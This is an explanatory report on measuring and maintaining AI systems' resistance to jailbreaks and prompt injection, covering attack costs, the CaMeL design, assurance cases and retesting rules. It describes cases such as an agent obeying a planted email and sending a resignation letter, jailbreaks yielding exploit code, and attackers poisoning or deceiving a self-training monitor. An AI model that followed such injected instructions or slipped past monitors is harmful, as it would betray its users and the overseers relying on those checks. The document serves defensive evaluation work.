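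$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Attempts | 1% chance per attempt | 0.1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer could truthfully say that the system in the middle column stops 99 percent of attack attempts, but someone who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly get through. If each attempt becomes ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many, which may be a small obstacle for a program that runs overnight. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts and the time or money spent on them.

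Budgets matter in the same way when AI systems do the attacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the company Irregular tested language models' hacking skills. They found that the models succeeded more often when allowed to process more text, and concluded that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 10 percent of harmful requests have a 10 percent chance of getting through on each attempt, and the other 90 percent never get through. The average success rate is 1 percent, as in the table. But 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request will succeed only about 10 percent of the time, not the 63 percent the formula gives, because repeated attempts help only with the vulnerable requests. An attacker who can recognise those requests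 and needs only one of them to get through will almost always succeed within 100 attempts.

Littlewood and colleagues describe two opposing effects on an attacker's chance of success per hour. Attackers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the chance should fall as those ideas run out, but they also learn from failure, which raises it. For example, an attacker guessing among 1,000 equally likely passwords has a 0.1 percent chance on the first guess and, if she never repeats one, a 1 percent chance on the next guess after 900 failures. Her list of failed guesses is also worth money to another attacker. The two effects might roughly cancel, which would make the simple model a fair approximation, but Littlewood's team left that question to experiments.

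The simple model also treats a hundred people each trying for an hour as equivalent to one person trying for a hundred hours. This equivalence seems unlikely to hold for AI systems. A hundred beginners may all copy the same few published attacks, while one expert could spend the hundred hours working out how the defence behaves. Once someone has found a weakness, further breaches through it may take little effort, so breaches tend to come in clusters. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues count only the first breach through each weakness when they measure effort.

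The safest way to report resistance is to measure it at several levels of attacker effort. Testers can state what share of targets attackers broke within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, or within one hour and one week, without assuming anything about how the attempts are related.

### How long experts take

UK AISI has published some of the best-known figures on how much effort it takes to attack language models. Its expert testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so jailbreaking did little to reduce the harm a successful attacker could do.

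The report compares the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model's took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. UK AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase and expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

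The "40 times" figure is based on only two durations, so it describes those two tests more than it estimates how much safeguards improved. If each duration came from a single search, and effort followed the simple model above, the true ratio between the average durations could be from about 1.1 to 1,600, at 95 percent confidence. The need for a new attack is further evidence that the second model was harder to break.

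Resistance also varies within a single model. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Companies have put special effort into a few kinds of misuse, so someone worried about fraud shouldn't rely on a figure for biological requests. A more capable model also isn't necessarily harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted.

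UK AISI's testers sometimes have help that ordinary attackers lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. Where testers have such access, an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours than they did.

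More recent results suggest that experts can still bypass safeguards. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before the model's launch in 2026, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of resilience as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

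### What an attack costs

FAR.AI measures resistance in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and used it on four leading models in July 2026. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations in one test and 500 expert-designed combinations in another.

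| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert combinations that worked | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000, if one exists |

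The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random. They don't include the work of building the toolkit or account for the advantage of expertise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

For example, 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all failed on two of the models. By the failure-free bound from the section on track records, this suggests that at most about 0.3 percent of the toolkit's combinations work on them. But the bound doesn't cover attacks outside the toolkit, such as adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses and which Timm and colleagues left out. Franco's tree search, which is adaptive, got some harmful replies from Fable 5, though these were single replies and not universal jailbreaks.

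### Limiting damage through design

Some designers assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they restrict what it can do. An agent that reads strangers' emails is much less dangerous if it can't also send files, spend money, or delete records. The simplest restrictions are read-only access, spending limits, and requiring a person's approval for important actions. These can make an agent much less useful, so researchers have looked for finer controls.

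One such control is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 to protect agents from prompt injection. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted material, and writes a short program that sets out the task's steps. The quarantined model reads the emails, web pages or documents and extracts what the program needs, but it can't use any tools. Even if hidden instructions completely fool the quarantined model, they can't add a step to the program.

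Even with this division, false data can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget to the company's accountant, whose address is in a recent email. An attacker who can tamper with the email replaces that address with his own. The agent still follows the plan "find the address, then send the budget", but it sends the budget to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by labeling every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before the agent uses a tool, a separate program checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or blocks the action. In the example, it would block sending the file because the new address isn't among the budget's permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* describes a newer design that adds formal rules about the order of events, so that a plan can be checked before it runs.

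*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark, with the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks comparable to before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports some loss of performance, a "comparatively modest utility cost", which it expects to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also reports that CaMeL was far more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that failed against adaptive attacks. The paper applies the design to groups of agents, where one agent may pass a planted instruction to the next. Each agent treats such material as data, so the instruction can't change any agent's plan.

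A fixed benchmark is weak evidence for most defences, but there is more reason to trust it for CaMeL. CaMeL doesn't try to recognise attacks, so rewording an attack shouldn't help. An adaptive attacker would have to find a mistake in CaMeL's rules or in the program that enforces them.

The design has limits even if the program is perfect. It controls where data go but doesn't check whether they are true, so a false figure in a document can still end up in a summary that the user relies on. Somebody also has to write the rules, and strict rules will block some legitimate work. Planning in advance also rules out some kinds of work.

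### Detecting and repairing a breach

Recovery time is measured from the start of a breach, but owners often know only when they discovered it. Staged failures can show how long detection takes and help estimate how many breaches go unnoticed.

Repair is easier to time than detection. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a case in which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate that user. CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and succeeded in about half its attempts. OpenAI released fixes within one business day. That measures how quickly OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, but not how quickly it would have detected them, since CAISI found them.

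Weaknesses in what a model has learned can take much longer to repair than ordinary software faults, and a variant of the attack may still work after the repair, as it did against KataGo. Developers should therefore report both the repair time and the effort required to break the repaired system. If experts needed 7 hours to break the original system and then got past the fix in 20 minutes, the developer blocked one attack but left the weakness largely in place. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again, which would allow it to publish both figures.

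UK AISI points out that developers can't patch open-weight models once they are released, because other people run their own copies. Anyone with a copy can also switch off separate monitoring programs and cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

### Weak testers, extra refusals and shared methods

A low attack success rate may mean only that the testers were weak. In FAR.AI's tests, random search broke Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1.8 percent of combinations, while experts using the same basic techniques broke it with 46 percent, about 26 times as often. The models ranked in nearly the same order whoever chose the combinations, because the experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. A cheap test may therefore be good enough to compare two systems while badly underestimating how easily either can be broken. Testers should report how skilled they were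 and what they spent.

A model can also look more resilient simply because it refuses more requests. OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A program that refused 91.5 percent of all requests at random would get the same score. Even a small rise in mistaken refusals matters when most users are honest. If 10 of every 1,000 cyber requests are malicious, raising the refusal rate on those from 59 to 91.5 percent stops about three more of them. But if the refusal rate on legitimate requests also rises by 2 percentage points, the model wrongly refuses about 20 more requests.

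The refusal rate on attacks should therefore appear alongside the refusal rate on similar harmless requests. OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than before and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is the right comparison, but the claim is the developer's own and covers requests in general rather than attacks specifically. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a tester's results may depend partly on how it has classified their account.

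The effort needed for a first successful attack can greatly overstate how well a system is protected if attackers share what they find. Suppose one expert spends 7 hours on a jailbreak and publishes it, and 99 other people then need 10 minutes each to use it. The average effort per attacker is about 14 minutes. In UK AISI's comparison, the expert behind the 10-minute result used a weakness that someone else had already made public. FAR.AI also took many of its building blocks from forums and code repositories. Timm and colleagues had to adapt them because developers often block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, but the underlying ideas still worked on two of the four models.

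Fast repair helps here because a published method is no longer useful once the developer blocks it. A measure of resistance should therefore include the effort needed to discover an attack, the effort needed to reuse it, and how long the reusable version kept working.

Attackers can also switch systems. If any of FAR.AI's four models would serve their purpose, the relevant price is the $58 for Grok 4.5, and stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would not raise it. UK AISI still sees value in protecting the most capable models, because the delay before others catch up gives society time to prepare. An attacker who wants money from a bank that runs a single agent can't switch systems and has to defeat that agent.

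## Reliability criteria that are updated as attacks change

A measurement of resilience describes one version of a system, tested against the attacks its testers knew about. An adaptive reliability criterion is a standard of evidence that developers must revise, or meet again, when attacks, the system or its use change. Durán accepts that new evidence can displace an indicator. An adaptive criterion also requires people to decide beforehand which events will reopen a claim and what has to happen next.

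Evidence of reliability can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month of data. Over nine months, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. The jailbreaks in circulation had changed, though nobody was trying to beat this detector. An attacker who adapted to it could probably have got past it much sooner.

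The system usually changes as well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. Developers retrain AI systems, update their data and give them new tools, and any of these changes can invalidate earlier evidence.

### How a claim expires

"The assistant resists prompt injection" is a poor claim because nobody can tell when it has stopped being true. A usable claim includes the system's version, its use, the threat model and the date of the tests. With these details, the owner knows to check the claim again if the developer updates the model, the owner connects it to new tools or data, someone publishes a new attack, or an incident reveals one. UK AISI lists similar reasons for retesting a model, including new kinds of access, new agent frameworks and new ways round safeguards. A claim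 also needs an expiry date, since the owner may not hear about these events.

Once a claim is under review, testers work out which evidence depended on what changed and run new tests to replace it. The owner then renews the claim, narrows it to the conditions that the new evidence supports, or withdraws it. Testing takes time, so the owner also needs an interim rule, such as switching off the affected tool, to keep people from relying on a claim that is in doubt.

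Sometimes the standard has to change too. Suppose a rule says that attacks may succeed on at most 5 percent of a fixed set of emails, and researchers then find that instructions hidden in calendar invitations get past the filters. Passing the old test again would be little evidence that the system is reliable, so the test has to include invitations as well.

### An email assistant that gains permission to send

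Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that summarises its customers' email but can't send anything. In March, testers attack version 3 on 200 tasks. They assume the attacker is an outsider who can email the user but never sees what the assistant writes. Hidden instructions produce a misleading summary in 10 tasks, or 5 percent. The company accepts this rate because users can open the original message, and it sets its reliability claim to expire in September.

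In June, the company lets the assistant send replies. The model is the same, so the evidence that it summarises ordinary mail accurately still holds, but the evidence about attacks does not. A successful attack could now leak a contract instead of spoiling a summary, so 5 percent may be far too high. The outsider may also get replies that show how each attempt went and help improve the next one. The new permission has therefore changed the threat model, although no attacker has learned a new technique.

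The testers repeat their attacks with message sending switched on, and the assistant sends private information in 24 of 200 tasks. The company can't renew the claim but might narrow it by requiring the user to approve messages that leave the customer's organisation, which would stop many leaks.

A test by OpenAI suggests that this rule is too weak. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes how OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it followed the email's hidden instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's CEO. A rule about outside addresses would not have stopped the letter, because it went to someone inside the company.

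The company therefore requires approval for every message. In the next test, none of 200 attacks gets a message out without approval, which puts the success rate at no more than about 1.5 percent for attacks of the same kind. The company renews the claim on the condition that every message needs approval. The claim now also assumes that users read what they approve, and testers need to check this separately, for example by showing users staged harmful drafts.

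In August, researchers publish the calendar attack. The assistant reads invitations too, so the company reopens the claim a month before it expires and blocks invitations until the testers have tried the attack. If the attack works and nobody can stop it, the company can withdraw the claim for invitations and keep it for email.

### Assurance cases that change during use

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. For the email assistant, the main claim might be that attackers will rarely get a harmful message sent. That claim would depend on two smaller ones, that no message is sent without approval and that users catch harmful drafts. Each would have its own dated evidence. If the company redesigns the approval screen but not the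 program behind it, only the claim about users catching harmful drafts needs new tests.

Larger cases can have hundreds of such connections. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), which covers families of related software products, not AI, warns that finding the parts a change has compromised can be laborious and error-prone if the argument is informal. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking the vulnerable parts in advance and estimating the cost of renewing their evidence. When an update, a new feature or a persistent alert reopens some of these parts, engineers would rank them by cost and importance to safety, then decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

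Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a full case for a hypothetical developer. The developer claims that its AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. The expected attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. Members of a red team, people whom the developer pays to attack the system, try to get harmful requests answered and record how long it takes. A simple model turns these times into an estimate of risk:

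$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. The functions $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ give the chance of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 10 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up first.

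The red team keeps working after the launch, and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. When it finds a faster method, $E(r)$ falls and the estimated risk rises. If the forecast risk exceeds the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline in a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the harm takes a long time to prepare.

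Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and the model's inputs highly uncertain. Their method also works only for harms that develop slowly. An email assistant can leak a document in seconds, so a one-month grace period would be useless, and its owner needs to be able to switch off sending immediately. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed a research question: when and how should developers update a safety case after deployment? Clymer and colleagues answer it for one kind of harm.

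### Rewards for finding weaknesses

An adaptive criterion works only if somebody finds new attacks and reports them. Many companies therefore pay outsiders who report a weakness. The developer in Clymer's example pays for jailbreaks, and also buys them on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might spend. A falling price is a warning that jailbreaks may be getting easier to find.

Developers can also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and ITPro reports that the company keeps retraining its agents against it, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. Internal testing found a new class of prompt injections, and in response OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent and strengthened its other safeguards. OpenAI doesn't expect to finish this work, because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted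 in Fortune, 2025).

### How well rapid repair generalises

A repair that blocks only the reported attack offers little protection, because attackers can change the wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They used six jailbreak strategies on three language models. For each strategy, they gave another language model a successful example, had it make about 1,000 attempts at writing similar ones, and trained a filter on the results.

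The filter cut attack success by 99.6 percent on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6 percent on altered versions of those strategies. One strategy disguised requests with simple codes such as the Caesar cipher, and the altered version used Morse code. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of text also did well against the original strategies but lost more of their effect on the altered ones.

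These are impressive results from six examples, but Morse code is similar to a Caesar cipher, and the experiment did not test repairs against an entirely different kind of attack. It also assumed that the developer finds out about each successful jailbreak, which may not happen if the attacker does not disclose it.

Piet's team studied repair over a longer period by retraining their jailbreak detector every week on its own verdicts, with no human labels after the first month. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent, with false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and worked as well as having people label everything. Weekly retraining works only while jailbreaks change gradually. For completely new ones, the team built a second method, which attaches a suspected jailbreak to questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. The second method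 missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained detector missed.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested repairs for AI agents that target the weakness behind a family of attacks. One repair checks that the agent is authorised before it takes a privileged action. Across seven families, the repairs lowered the attack success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. Two families, which rely on fictional framing and faked trust, still succeeded about 33 points more often than the other five. An owner who renewed a claim based on the average would have missed this difference.

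### A claim that a government reopened

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of how a reported jailbreak took a leading model out of service. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

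The company then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and access returned on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Peng's results suggest that variants would get through more often.

Anthropic disagreed with the suspension and called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and a full suspension was out of proportion. But someone has to establish this before the claim can be renewed, and Anthropic has an obvious interest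 in the answer.

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak's rating can change over time. One that let a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, but it would have rated much higher in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. A criterion that is updated as attacks change can therefore become less strict as well as stricter.

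### What official documents require

The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy gives developers and testers common terms for attacks such as evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, and describes ways to mitigate them. It is voluntary and doesn't set a timetable for retesting. NIST has argued elsewhere that security evaluations must constantly evolve, because attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences.

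Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires them to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The article sets no frequency for testing these properties. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A new attack on an unchanged system is not a modification, but other articles require providers to keep reviewing risks and monitoring the system in use.

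These duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 15 would usually not cover an ordinary email assistant.

ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard for how organisations manage AI, requires adopters to repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. This is closer to an adaptive criterion, but a risk assessment need not include an actual attack. The Fraunhofer institute's assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), makes "control of dynamics" a separate risk area under reliability, fairness and transparency.

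UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state their requirements and assumptions, list their safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The guidance leaves the interval between reassessments to the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 company policies included rules for updating them, but only nine stated how often evaluations would take place.

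Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but attacks don't keep to a calendar. Suppose events that invalidate a claim happen at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average, and nobody notices them until the next test. With a test every $T$ years, the share of time for which the claim is out of date averages

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

With four such events a year, a claim that testers check annually is out of date about 75 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 15 percent. An annual audit is therefore more useful as a check that a company responds to events when they happen than as the only retest.

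### Keeping results comparable

Critics can object that a test that keeps changing is useless for comparison over time. Suppose attacks succeeded on 8 percent of tasks in 2026 and 20 percent in 2027. Either the system became weaker or the attacks became stronger. Testers can find out by keeping the old attacks and the old version of the system, and running every combination:

| | 2026 attacks | 2027 attacks |
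|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | 8% | 35% |
| 2027 version | 3% | 20% |

In this example, the new version resists both sets of attacks better than the old one, even though the headline figure went up. Franco's comparison of Claude models does not include the newer attacker against the older models. The fixed test will become less useful as developers learn its contents, but it can still detect an update that undoes an earlier repair.

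Developers may also fit their defences to each new test, as happened in KataGo's nine rounds of training. Clymer's hypothetical developer avoids this by not training on the red team's attacks, except through the same patching process that runs in ordinary use. Another safeguard is to give the developer some of the new attacks to defend against, then retest the system with others written by a different team.

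### Who can afford to keep testing

Constant retesting favours large firms. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which a company of ten people can't do. Small firms also tend to build on other companies' models, and may not hear when those models change.

Firms can avoid some of this cost. A firm that knows which evidence depends on which part of the system can retest only what has changed. It can also give its agent fewer permissions, which leaves less to test. Suppliers could announce every model update and share their own test results, and firms with similar products could pay for tests together. Adaptive testing would still be expensive for a small firm whose agent has wide powers, but the firm's inability to pay for it doesn't reduce the risk of an attack.

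### Monitoring that attackers can deceive

Attackers can also deceive the monitoring that is supposed to reopen a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to update a safety case automatically while a system runs. Confidence in a claim rises while there are no violations and falls promptly when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a simulation of a driving function that detects construction cones. The rule makes sense for accidents, but an attacker who has found a flaw can wait to exploit it while confidence rises.

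An attacker who gets prompts past Piet's self-training detector also gets them labelled harmless in next week's training data, which amounts to data poisoning. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence in an assurance case, so an error in those tools or an attack on them could affect the argument itself.

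Owners can limit the damage by letting a claim expire on schedule even after a quiet period. They can have people label a random sample of inputs, and stage attacks to test whether the monitor detects them. Attackers may also flood the owner with trivial reports. If any report of a jailbreak is enough to shut a system down, a rival or a vandal can keep it out of service this way. The owner has to judge quickly which reports are serious. Until a report is confirmed, restricting the affected function is usually safer than ignoring the report or switching off the whole system.
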